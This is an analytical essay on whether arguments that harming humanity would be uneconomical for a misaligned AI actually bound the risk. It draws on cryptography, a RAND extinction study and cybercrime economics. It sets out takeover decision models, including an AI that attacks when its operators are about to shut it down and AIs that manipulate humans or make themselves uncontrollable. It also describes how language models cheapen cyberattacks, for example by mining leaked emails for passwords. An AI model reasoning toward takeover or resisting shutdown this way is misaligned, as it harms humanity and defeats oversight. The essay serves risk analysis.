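# When arguments that an AI would find a harm uneconomical actually bound risk

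## What a cost argument says and what it assumes

A cost argument is an argument that a harm is unlikely because the agent able to cause it would find it wasteful. Such arguments are common in the debate over whether advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, asks why an AI at odds with humanity would stay on Earth when the rest of the solar system has far more matter and energy. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Joe Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), argues that war is costly and wasteful, so an AI would usually do better by trade and compromise. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AIs should have basic legal rights because trade with humans creates immense value in the long run and violence destroys it.

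The AI in these arguments is usually misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended, and often a superintelligence. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this as an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. A cost argument is attractive because it seems to work even for such an AI, since it relies only on arithmetic and not on the AI's goodwill. If the argument succeeds, it gives a bound, which is an upper limit on the probability or size of a harm that holds as long as the stated assumptions do.

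### The common form

Behind all three examples lies one inequality. An agent, meaning anything that picks actions in order to reach its goals, attempts a harm only if

p·G − C > A

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, G is what the agent gains from success, C is what the attempt costs it, and A is the value of the best thing it could do instead, which economists call the opportunity cost of the attempt. G, C and A are all measured in progress toward the agent's own goals, so for the stock example of an AI that wants paperclips, the unit is paperclips. Calling Earth too small is mostly a claim that G is low. Calling war wasteful is a claim about C, and calling humans useful is a claim about A, because an AI that kills humans gives up trade with them.

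Suppose an attempt at a harm costs C = 100 and succeeds with probability p = 0.5, and the agent's best alternative is worth A = 0. The agent breaks even when the gain from success is (C + A)/p = 200. A gain of 150 is worth 75 in expectation, which is less than the attempt costs, so the agent does not make it. A gain of 250 is worth 125 in expectation, so the agent goes ahead. Knowing that a harm costs 100 is therefore not enough to predict whether it will happen, because that also depends on how much the agent stands to gain.

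C can depend on p, the chance of success, because a failed attempt can cost more than a successful one. Carlsmith's essay breaks an AI's decision about takeover into five factors: how much it values its "best benign alternative", how much it values having taken over, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, its chance of success, and how much it dislikes trying and failing. C combines the dislike of the means and the dislike of failure. If the attempt takes 40 in effort and failure brings a further loss of 120, the expected cost at even odds is 40 + 0.5 × 120, which is 100 as before. If the agent becomes more skilful and p rises to 0.9, the expected cost drops to 52 and the break-even gain falls from 200 to about 58, so the gain of 150 that did not justify an attempt at even odds now easily does.

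Carlsmith considers the limiting case in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). An AI that can take over extremely easily, by many different routes, need not worry about failure and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. C is then close to zero and p close to one, so the condition shrinks to G > A, and any advantage of takeover over the best alternative, however slight, is enough. Barnett had already objected, in the comments on the 2024 essay, that a takeover can be easy and still irrational. As conquest gets easier, its extra benefit over compromise may shrink too, and an AI that puts the net benefit at minus one paperclip will not attempt it. The objection is algebraically correct, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the difference between G and A instead of the cost of fighting, and that difference depends on what the AI wants and what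 others offer it.

### Six premises

To get from the inequality to a bound, six things have to be true.

1. There is a lower limit on cost: the least the harm would cost any agent, including one that knows methods nobody has thought of yet. The price of the cheapest known method is not such a limit, since it shows only that the harm costs no more than that. Kornetzke reasons that a superintelligence would have strategies humans cannot imagine, and so would have many ways of avoiding extermination. Perhaps so, but cheap methods of extermination may be among the things humans cannot imagine.

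2. There is an upper limit on gain, measured by the agent's own goals. Carlsmith discusses an example of Bostrom's in which an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip seizes the world in order to check and recheck that the paperclip exists. Such an AI has almost nothing to gain, and as Carlsmith remarks, a 1% chance that the attempt ends with the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed would make takeover look like a poor plan. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has no ceiling short of all the matter it can reach. The size of the target does not settle the question. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), a report of a talk by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, Earth's portion of the Sun's light comes to less than a billionth. That is a small share. It is a small gain only for an agent that has little use for it, or that would have to spend more than a billionth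 of its resources to get it.

3. The agent has a better alternative, and that alternative is itself harmless. It also has to be something the agent would lose by doing the harm. A burglar with a good day job does not give up the job by stealing at night, unless the police catch him. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, makes this point against the suggestion that an AI would go and mine asteroids instead: it could do both. As for harmlessness, Kornetzke's list of things a superintelligence might do in place of extermination includes manipulating humans and making itself impossible to control. If those are the options that beat extermination, the argument limits one catastrophe by predicting another.

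4. The agent chooses the harm, which does not arise as a side effect. Side-effect harm comes from pursuing something else, so that avoiding it is what costs the agent something. One reader of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* imagined self-replicating factories that spread across the ocean floor until their waste heat boils the seas. Killing people is not a separate expense in that story. Keeping them alive would be, because the AI would have to build less, or build more slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the economists' own term for this in a 2016 exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan published: for an AI that wants paperclips, leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost, namely the paperclips it could have made from that person's atoms. Here a high cost makes the harm more likely.

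5. The agent weighs the costs correctly and acts on the result. Go back to the agent with a cost of 100, a possible gain of 150 and an even chance of success. If it wrongly believes that its chance is 0.8, it expects 120 for its 100 and attacks, at an average loss of 25. Carlsmith is open about assuming rational choice and decent calibration. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that AI systems must come close to that ideal. Working out the best action exactly is computationally intractable, so every real system falls short of it, and she describes a useful machine built entirely of reflexes ("if body is in hallway, move North") that would tidy a house without weighing anything. Grace offers this as a reason for less worry, since such a machine would not go looking for new routes to its goal. It gives no support to a cost argument, though. A system that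 does not count gains does not count costs either.

6. All of this holds for every relevant agent and over the whole period in question. Grace observes that a system with short-term goals has no reason to seize the universe, just as a player who cares only about the timed chess game on the board has no reason to start investing. That may well describe most AI systems, but a bound has to cover the rest of them too. It also has to survive changes in circumstance. Costs can fall as technology spreads, and A can collapse overnight. Suppose the operators of an AI are about to shut it down, and the AI values its best remaining alternative at −60. An attack worth −25 on average is now the better choice, and the gain of 150 suffices after all.

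People who use cost arguments seldom defend all six assumptions. Kornetzke, in asking "why stay here?", addresses the AI's alternatives and takes the other assumptions for granted. Barnett is more careful. He says he is objecting to violent or unlawful takeover, and concedes that his argument doesn't cover a lawful, peaceful transfer of control to AIs.

### Uneconomical, impossible, deterred, unwanted

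A harm is uneconomical when the agent could do it and would gain something from it, but not enough to justify the cost. This is easy to confuse with three other reasons for not acting. The harm may be impossible, in which case p stays at zero whatever the agent spends. Others may have deterred the agent by guarding the target or threatening to retaliate, in which case they impose the cost. Or the agent may not want the harm, in which case G is zero or less whatever the cost.

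Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, argues that AI would not want to destroy humanity. On this account, people imagine AI rising against humanity because they attribute to it emotions and drives that machines do not have. This resembles the cost argument but does not depend on cost. If it is right, it would hold even if destroying humanity cost nothing. It also has a different weak point, since an AI with no hostile drives might still want the land, the energy or the atoms.

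Barnett's case mixes two of the four. War uses up resources whoever the enemy is, and to that extent takeover is uneconomical. But much of the loss he describes comes from humans and other AIs who would fight back, and from the penalties that follow a defeat. That part is deterrence, which lasts only as long as someone maintains the means to resist. Grace similarly observes that particularly evil humans mostly do nothing too objectionable, because doing so is not in their interests. She adds that incentives can probably keep a smaller range of values in line in more capable creatures.

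The differences matter because each reason fails under different conditions. If the AI cannot cause the harm, that holds whatever it wants. Deterrence has to be maintained, and it needs defenders whom the AI cannot disable first. If the only safeguard is that the AI does not want the harm, safety depends entirely on its training. Calling a harm uneconomical is the most demanding claim of the four, since it requires facts about both the world (what the harm costs and what alternatives the AI has) and the AI's goals. In practice the reasons also work together. Carlsmith distinguishes shaping an AI's options from shaping its motivations, and points out that societies prevent crime by both means, making it hard to get away with and teaching children that it is wrong.

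### How much confidence a cost argument can carry

Suppose a cost argument is right about nearly everyone. There are 1,000 agents able to attempt the harm, and each has only a 0.1% chance of being an exception, whether through odd goals, a cheaper method or a bad estimate of its odds of success. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one exception is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To bring it down to 1%, each agent's chance would have to be about one in 100,000. The result is the same for 100 agents over ten years if each has a fresh 0.1% chance every year. An exception may attempt the harm and fail. But where one successful attempt is enough for a catastrophe, showing that the attempt is uneconomical for a typical agent provides little reassurance.

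That calculation depends heavily on the agents being independent, and AI systems may not be. A thousand copies of one model, all with the same goals and in the same position, are closer to a single agent. The chance that any of them is an exception then drops towards 0.1%, but if one is, all thousand are, and they may be able to act together.

A cost argument may also simply be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to allow for this. A report that puts a risk at one in a billion has given the probability of the catastrophe on the condition that the report's argument is sound. The risk that matters is

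P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

In the paper's own example, the argument looks very solid. It has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported one in a billion.

The appropriate numbers for cost arguments about AI are less extreme. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the argument is sound, and puts the risk at 0.1% if it is and 20% if it is not. The total risk is 0.09% plus 2%, or about 2.1%. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the case in which the argument is unsound, so refining the 0.1% makes little difference. Halving it leaves the total above 2%, while raising confidence in the argument from 90% to 95% lowers the total to 1.1%.

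To be 90% sure that all six premises hold, one would have to be about 98% sure of each, given the others. At 95% each, the overall confidence is about 74% and the total risk is 5.4%. Ord and colleagues offer some evidence on how often careful work goes wrong, though from a different field. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and they treat such rates as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also divide soundness into an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculation. In a cost argument the calculation is trivial, and nearly all the doubt is about the model, meaning the goals, costs and alternatives attributed to the agent.

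When an argument puts a risk extremely low, doubt about the argument should raise the estimate, because practically any other figure is higher. Ord and colleagues make this point while accepting that, for risks in general, such doubt might just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies their reasoning to hazardous experiments, where the physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than the chance of an error in the reasoning that produced them.

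A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent cost arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, and either would be enough alone, the chance that both fail is 1%, and the total risk in the example falls from 2.1% to about 0.3%. The arguments from the smallness of Earth, the waste of war and the usefulness of humans are not independent, because each depends on the AI's gain being limited. All three could fail together for an AI that wanted everything within reach and had no use for people.

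## How to know the least a harm would cost

A cost argument needs a lower limit on cost, and the price of known methods cannot supply one. Let K be the methods that people know and M all the methods that would work. Since K is part of M,

cost of the cheapest method in M ≤ cost of the cheapest method in K

and the gap between the two sides can be of any size. One example is enough to prove that a harm costs at most so much. A claim that it costs at least so much has to cover every method in M.

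Cryptographers routinely make claims about the minimum resources an attack would need. They design ciphers so that reading a message without the key should take more resources than any attacker has, and other cryptographers publicly try to prove them wrong. Their record is therefore a good test of how far such claims can be trusted.

### Work factor

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) borrows from analysts of physical security the principle of comparing the cost of getting around a protection, its "work factor", with the resources of the likely attacker. Its example is a four-letter password, which has 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing guesses at a terminal, at five seconds each, would need about 26 days without sleep to try them all. A computer that tries a million passwords a second would need less than half a second.

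They also warned that the principle applies only imperfectly to computers. Many protections are logically impossible to defeat by systematic attack, so an intruder has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a programming mistake, and nobody can estimate reliably how long that will take. They called security a "negative kind of requirement" because showing that a system is secure means showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. The one-time pad, for example, is a cipher that is provably unbreakable if the key is random, as long as the message and never reused. Soviet intelligence relied on it in the 1940s, but some of the key pages had been printed twice, which allowed American codebreakers to read part of the traffic.

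For modern ciphers, the part of an attacker's work that can be calculated, trying every possible key, is far out of reach. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys. A billion machines, each trying 10^12 keys a second, would need about 10 billion years to try them all, and on average half that to find the right one. These figures don't depend on what the attacker wants. Machine speed would have to double 33 times to cut the full search to about a year, and the designer could offset that by making the key 33 bits longer.

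All this holds only against an attacker who tries every key. If the attacker can learn about the cipher only by feeding in keys, there is a proof that no method on an ordinary computer works much better. A large quantum computer under the same restriction would need only about 2^64 steps, using a search method that Lov Grover published in 1996. But a real cipher's design is normally public, and a pattern in the design might let an attacker rule out most keys without trying them. Nobody has proved that the 128-bit ciphers in use are free of such patterns.

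### Two ciphers that were cheaper to break than officials thought

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977. Its 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10^16 possible values. That year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. Officials were still defending the cipher in March 1998, when Robert Litt of the US Justice Department pointed out that decrypting a single message had taken 14,000 Pentium computers four months. But that figure applied only to one method, borrowing ordinary computers. In July the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that had cost less than $250,000.

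The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one after roughly a quarter of the possible keys. So the error was in the estimated price of trying a key, not in the number of keys. The builders' motive matters too. A thief might well have found $250,000 too much to pay for one message, but the foundation wanted to show that the cipher was weak, and it could do that by decrypting any message.

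Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, failed in a different way. The army version, with three rotors chosen from five and ten plugboard cables, had about 1.6 × 10^20 settings. A thousand people each testing one setting a second would have needed five billion years to try them all. German reviewers repeatedly examined the machine's security during the war and concluded that breaking it was possible in theory but would take an impractical amount of effort.

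By then Polish and British codebreakers had been reading Enigma traffic for years. Nearly all of the huge number came from the plugboard, which alone allowed about 150 million million arrangements. The British bombe, a machine designed by Alan Turing and improved by Gordon Welchman, avoided trying them one by one. The codebreakers guessed a stretch of the original message, and for each rotor position the bombe traced what that guess implied about the plugboard. A contradiction ruled out that position for every plugboard arrangement, so there were only about a million rotor settings to test, which was feasible. The German figure was correct for a search of every possible setting, but the codebreakers' method didn't require one.

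### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Theoretical computer scientists try to make claims about every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, but they have mostly had to assume these claims are true. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow acknowledged that the field lacks the tools to prove strong lower limits and so relies on assumptions that certain problems are hard. He said nobody could be completely confident in the stronger assumptions, but he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future.

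The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is one of the best-known conjectures about the least work a problem requires. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all be met at once. With n variables, there are 2^n combinations to try. If ETH is true, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time, for some constant c > 0. A better algorithm might reduce the factor by which each additional variable multiplies the work, but could never reduce it to 1. A cost argument requires a lower limit of this kind.

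The exponential time hypothesis stood for 27 years until October 2026, when OpenAI published an algorithm that refuted it. An AI had found the algorithm, and its proof was machine-checked. Fortnow gives the running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Apart from a modest factor, it is 2 raised to a constant times n·log log n/√(log n), an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of it on October 16 with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output, about as much text as a hundred novels.

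Other results have lost their support too. Researchers had used ETH and its stronger version, SETH, to show that many other problems are hard, among them finding a large group of mutually connected points in a network. Those proofs all assumed that ETH or SETH is true, so they now establish nothing. The lower limits they gave may still be correct, as Fortnow notes, and nobody has yet shown that they are wrong.

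There has been no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's settings that the faster of its two versions does anything cleverer than trying every combination only on inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. ETH also never guaranteed the 10 billion years in the key-search example, because it describes how effort grows as a problem grows without limit, and a deployed cipher has one fixed size. Someone could rewrite the search for a 128-bit key as a 3-SAT problem, but it would have many thousands of variables, and even with a modest saving, solving it could take far more work than trying 2^128 keys. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out more generally that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a standard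 built on it.

Researchers have nevertheless used the refutation to speed up attacks slightly on structured lattices, the mathematics behind several new standards meant to withstand quantum computers, according to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers. The assessment is mainly about a separate and larger result, a quantum attack on the same lattice family, which Anthropic reported in November. This attack is currently hopeless against the actual standards because it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, and older attacks require less computation. But the group expects improvements soon.

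Someone may know of a cheaper attack than the cheapest one published. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. Zvi (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted this advice, but that to the best of his understanding nobody has "cracked" deployed encryption. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) also sees no immediate threat.

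### What a failed search is worth

Two years earlier, Gasarch had drafted an explanation of why experts believed ETH, which he ruefully published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). It also covered two similar conjectures. One held that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers can't be done in substantially fewer than n² steps, and the other that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps. For all three, his first reason was that many people had looked for something faster without success, which he called "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. By the time he published the draft, AI had refuted all three conjectures.

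Some of these refutations were by small margins. The exponent for the three-number problem fell from 2 to 1.9992, which saves less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers, ignoring fixed overheads. Three refutations in a month also do not mean that most such beliefs are false. Another of Gasarch's favourite assumptions, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true, and the best known, that P differs from NP, is still open.

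A failed search for a cheap method is evidence that none exists, but its strength depends on how likely the searchers were to find one if it did. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a cheap method exists. If the searchers had a 90% chance of finding an existing method, their failure lowers that probability to about 9%. If they had only a 20% chance, the probability is still about 44%. If only a more capable mind could find the method, the failure of human searchers leaves the probability almost unchanged.

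It therefore matters who has searched and how hard. Anthropic told the review group that it had found no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no improved classical attack on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure against quantum computers. The group also asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. Outsiders could then judge whether a particular failure is closer to the 9% case or the 44% case.

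### Whether killing everyone would be too hard

A common "at least" claim is that killing every human would be too difficult or expensive even for a very capable AI. The most careful public attempt to examine this claim is a 2025 study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. They considered nuclear war, pandemics and changes to the climate. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the team found that extinction was possible but extremely difficult, and that pandemics were a greater threat than the other two. Vermeer still calls for stronger safety measures and planning.

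The hypothesis covers any tools, but the team tested only three kinds. Finding a clear route to extinction would have refuted it. The team's failure to find one makes the hypothesis more likely, by an amount that depends on how good the search was. That search was weaker than the search for flaws in standard ciphers, which thousands of specialists have attacked for decades. Those specialists can test an idea on a real cipher the same day, and they become famous if it works. Nobody can run a trial of human extinction, and anyone who thought of a plausible new method would have strong reasons to keep it secret, so the lack of published methods is weak evidence that none exist. The AI is also assumed to be better at searching than the team.

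A good reply is that ETH was a claim in pure mathematics, where thinking is enough to overturn a limit, while global harm takes place in the physical world. There, even a brilliant plan needs materials, equipment and time, and an untested plan usually goes wrong. Whatever method an AI used, it would also have to reach people on every continent, including some who live in great isolation and some who had prepared. These facts protect humanity somewhat as key length protects a cipher.

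The number and dispersal of people set a weaker bound than key length does, however. Key length fixes the number of possible keys, and an attacker who can only guess must spend computation on each guess. Harming many people would require a similar minimum only if the attacker had to spend effort on each person reached. A pandemic spreads without further effort from whoever started it, which helps explain why it is the hardest of the three cases to dismiss. It is also unclear how much of the difficulty RAND found is a physical minimum and how much comes from people noticing and responding. Much of it must come from people, since the study says an AI would need to be able to deceive them and avoid detection. The difficulty that people create through deterrence and defence can weaken.

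The study's scope limits its conclusions in two further ways. First, it assumed an AI that has extinction as its objective, so the cost it discusses is that of killing people deliberately. If people died as a side effect of something else, the relevant cost would be that of sparing them. Second, extinction requires that nobody survives. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, so it would count as a failed attempt. The last few survivors may cost far more to reach than everyone else together, so the minimum cost of extinction could be high even if the minimum cost of collapsing civilisation, or of a takeover that leaves most people alive, is low.

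RAND's work supports a lower probability of deliberate extinction by the means people already know about, but it does not establish a minimum cost that would hold against a superintelligence. Cryptographers have no proven minimum for breaking their ciphers either, and they plan accordingly. CIRG recommends the highest security level that each application can support, combinations of schemes that rest on different mathematics, and systems in which a broken scheme can be replaced quickly. A cipher's designer can make it much safer by lengthening the key, because each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the user. Humanity can also make itself harder to kill, for instance by detecting outbreaks earlier, but no measure available to it gives nearly as much protection for as little effort.

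## Computer crime: where the need for profit limits attacks

Around 2010, close to two billion people used the internet, and many of them neglected even basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm in any year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain why so much less harm happened than was possible. They argued that most of the possible attacks would lose money.

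Security engineers traditionally imagine one defender facing one attacker who will try everything, but this can't be every user's situation because users far outnumber attackers. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley shows that even if there were two million online criminals, about a third as many as there were software developers, users would outnumber them by a thousand to one. If every user did face such an attacker, nearly all would be compromised, since any weakness would be fatal and nearly everyone has some.

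Criminals therefore have to choose, and Herley assumes that those who want money choose by profit. An attack is worth making only if

E[G] − C > 0

where E[G] is the average gain over all attempts, including failures, and C is the cost of an attempt. This is the general condition for attempting a harm, with the attacker's best alternative set to zero. C covers more than breaking in, since the attacker also has to find victims and turn access into money. Work factor compares the cost of an attack with the attacker's resources. Herley compares it with the proceeds, so his condition can stop even an attacker with plenty to spend.

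Florêncio and Herley give the example of a bank account that anyone can get into if they know the name of the customer's dog. Some customers are vulnerable to this, but a thief who made a business of it would lose money, because finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the occasional account they unlocked was worth.

### Choosing whom to attack

Herley divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets, N. Some attacks scale, which means that

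C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)

so doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost. Spam is the familiar case. All other attacks need some effort for each target, and their cost is proportional to N.

Attacks that scale reach nearly everyone, and Herley advises everyone to defend against them. But a message sent to millions soon attracts the attention of defenders and rival criminals. Most known types of attack do not scale, including any that require research on the victim, a long conversation or physical presence.

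An attacker who spends effort on each target reaches far fewer people and has to make more from each of them. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a 2010 paper, Herley argued that this is profitable only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can see who they are. Wealth is concentrated enough. Herley put the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%, and attacking the rest would lower the attacker's returns.

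Seeing who is worth attacking is harder. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and that the attacker needs one success in every 20 attacks to break even. A million people then include 100 profitable targets. If some visible sign, such as an occupation or a postcode, marks half of them, the attacker finds 50 and can afford 950 failures. The sign may therefore appear on no more than 950 of the other 999,900 people. Herley has a simple rule for such cases. If T is the success rate the attacker needs and d is the share of people who are profitable targets, the sign must be commoner among profitable targets than among everyone else by a factor of about

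T/d = (1/20) / (1/10,000) = 500

The rule is an approximation, and the exact factor in this example is 526.

Few signs of a profitable target are that good. For comparison, Herley cites mammograms, which doctors have had decades and millions of cases to refine. By his figures, a positive result is about 14.5 times as common in women who have cancer as in women who don't. A criminal with an equally good sign would find one profitable target in about 690 attacks. A stricter sign would raise the success rate but miss most of the profitable targets. In another of Herley's examples, where one person in 100,000 is profitable and one attack in ten has to succeed, the attacker can go after less than 1% of the profitable targets. Criminals also have trouble getting started, because they must find many profitable targets before they can learn to recognize them.

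Breaking into an account or computer does not by itself make money. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, and Herley mentions anecdotal reports of stolen logins on sale for fractions of a penny on the dollar. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 but apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

Herley infers that attacks have substantial costs partly from what criminals fail to do. If an attack cost nothing, somebody would use it on every target all the time, and spam would overwhelm all other traffic. Criminals' failure to find such an attack is good evidence of these costs, at least for methods within their reach, because many people are looking for cheaper methods, they keep what they earn, and a method that works on a large scale soon becomes visible.

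The argument is also easier to support than a cost argument about catastrophe, because it only has to be true of attackers on average. If one criminal in a thousand misjudges the odds and robs an unprofitable victim, that victim suffers but the total harm hardly changes.

### Attackers who avoid new work

Criminals also have to choose which software flaws to exploit. Earlier studies had found that about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases accounted for the risk from mass attacks on the web. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explained this by supposing that attackers avoid new work as long as their old tools are still profitable.

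In their model, an attacker pays a large fixed cost to build a tool that exploits a flaw, and then very little to go on using it. Income from the tool falls as people repair their machines. If there are N machines and a fraction θ of them have the flaw, the number still open after time t is

N·θ·e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate of repair. Repair is slow. One study they cite found that it could take more than six months to repair 90% of vulnerable machines. Even if it took exactly six months, half the machines would still be open after nearly two months, and one in a hundred after a year.

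The attacker puts off building a tool for another flaw as long as

C/(r·N) > δ/(λ + δ) × (θ_new − θ_old)

Here C is the cost of building the new tool, r is the income from each machine, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The last bracket is the additional fraction of machines that the attacker could break into with the new tool.

Three predictions follow. First, mass attackers should use only one flaw in each version of a program. A second flaw in the same version opens the same machines, so it adds no gain, and any cost is a reason to wait. Second, they should prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, because these cost less to attack. Third, they should be slow to take up new flaws. With ordinary discount rates, the expected delay was more than 100 days.

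The researchers tested the model on two million attack signatures, records made when Symantec's security software recognised an attack. The records came from more than a million computers and covered up to three years, ending around 2013. They paired successive attacks on similar machines. If the model was right, the second attack should usually exploit the same flaw as the first, less often a flaw in a different version of the program, and hardly ever a different flaw in the same version.

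Repeated use of the same flaw was the most common pattern in all four categories of software. The full predicted order held for plug-ins, while for server software the two rarer patterns were too close in frequency to separate. For Internet Explorer, those two patterns appeared in the reverse order, entirely because of one pair of flaws. The exploit code for one flaw was essentially the code for the other, rearranged and with some names changed. The second exploit had taken almost no work to build, so under the model attackers had no reason to hold back. When the researchers removed that pair, the Internet Explorer data matched the predicted order.

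Attackers also kept using old tools. In about 20% of cases, attacks 1,000 days apart relied on the same ones. The results of the statistical tests of cost and delay were also in the predicted direction, but the model explained only about 10% of the variation in the number of machines attacked.

Much the same data could also have arisen because only a handful of people have the skill to build these tools, and they are busy. Allodi and colleagues doubt this, because many sellers compete in the underground markets, but they could not rule it out because they could not observe the toolmakers. Which explanation is right may not matter much for predicting the effect of AI, since AI could relieve a shortage of skilled people as well as make their work cheaper.

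### Where the profit condition stops protecting people

Herley applies his condition only to attackers who want money. Someone who wants to deface a website or read a celebrity's messages succeeds by getting in and doesn't need to turn the access into money. Allodi and colleagues also exclude the specialised groups that put large resources into a few chosen targets.

Some of those groups work for states, which can spend heavily on stealing a secret that nobody would buy. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now traces most nationally significant incidents to foreign governments. The agency's chief executive attributes 75% of attacks on the country's infrastructure to hostile states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The need for profit explains why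 ordinary users mostly escape attack, but it doesn't apply to the attackers behind most major incidents, or to anyone else with unusual aims.

Both Herley and Allodi and colleagues add that the limit vanishes if an attack costs nothing. In Herley's example it vanishes well before that. The success rate an attacker needs is the cost of an attack divided by the gain from a success, so it falls in step with the cost:

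| Cost of each attack | Success rate needed | How much commoner the sign must be among profitable targets |
|---|---|---|
| As in Herley's example | 1 in 20 | 500 times |
| 10 times lower | 1 in 200 | 50 times |
| 100 times lower | 1 in 2,000 | 5 times |
| 500 times lower | 1 in 10,000 | No sign needed |

If the cost of an attack falls a hundredfold, the attacker can rely on a sign that predicts profitable targets much less well than a mammogram predicts cancer. If it falls 500-fold, the attacker can choose people at random and still break even. Better ways of spotting profitable targets would help the attacker even at the old cost, though Herley implied that meeting a still harder standard, a factor of 5,000, would take rare skill in machine learning.

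### How AI changes the calculation

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would soon change these sums. They measure an attack by

value = (profit per exploit) × (number of people affected) − (cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit)

The first prediction is that criminals will turn to software with few users. Such software is usually easier to attack, but not by enough to make up for having fewer victims. Attacking a program with 10,000 users probably costs much less than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less.

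Suppose an attacker makes an average of 10 cents per user. The popular program brings in $1 million, which easily covers an exploit costing $200,000. The obscure one brings in only $1,000, so the attacker would lose $19,000 even if the exploit cost a tenth as much, $20,000. If AI cuts that $20,000 to $200, attacking the obscure program makes a profit of $800.

They also predict large-scale attacks tailored to each victim. Until now an attacker could either put a great deal of work into one valuable target or send the same crude demand to everyone. A model that can read each victim's files can look for whatever that person would pay most to protect. In Herley's terms, an attack that used to need human effort for every target begins to scale.

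To estimate the price, the researchers had models search half a million emails from about 150 employees of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. A model found over 600 passwords, more than 95% of them genuine. Conventional software found slightly more than 300, just under 70% of them genuine. The cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100 for the whole archive, or roughly 40 to 67 cents per employee, compared with $1.50 in total for the conventional search. The researchers calculated that the extra expense paid off if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

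That test used an old archive the researchers already had, so it left out the cost of breaking in and of collecting any money. The researchers acknowledged that some of the attacks they studied were still too expensive to use widely. Their forecast relied on falling prices, and they noted that one small model was already more precise than the original GPT-4 was at launch, for a hundredth of the price. Mistakes by the models matter less than one might expect. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the value and carries on.

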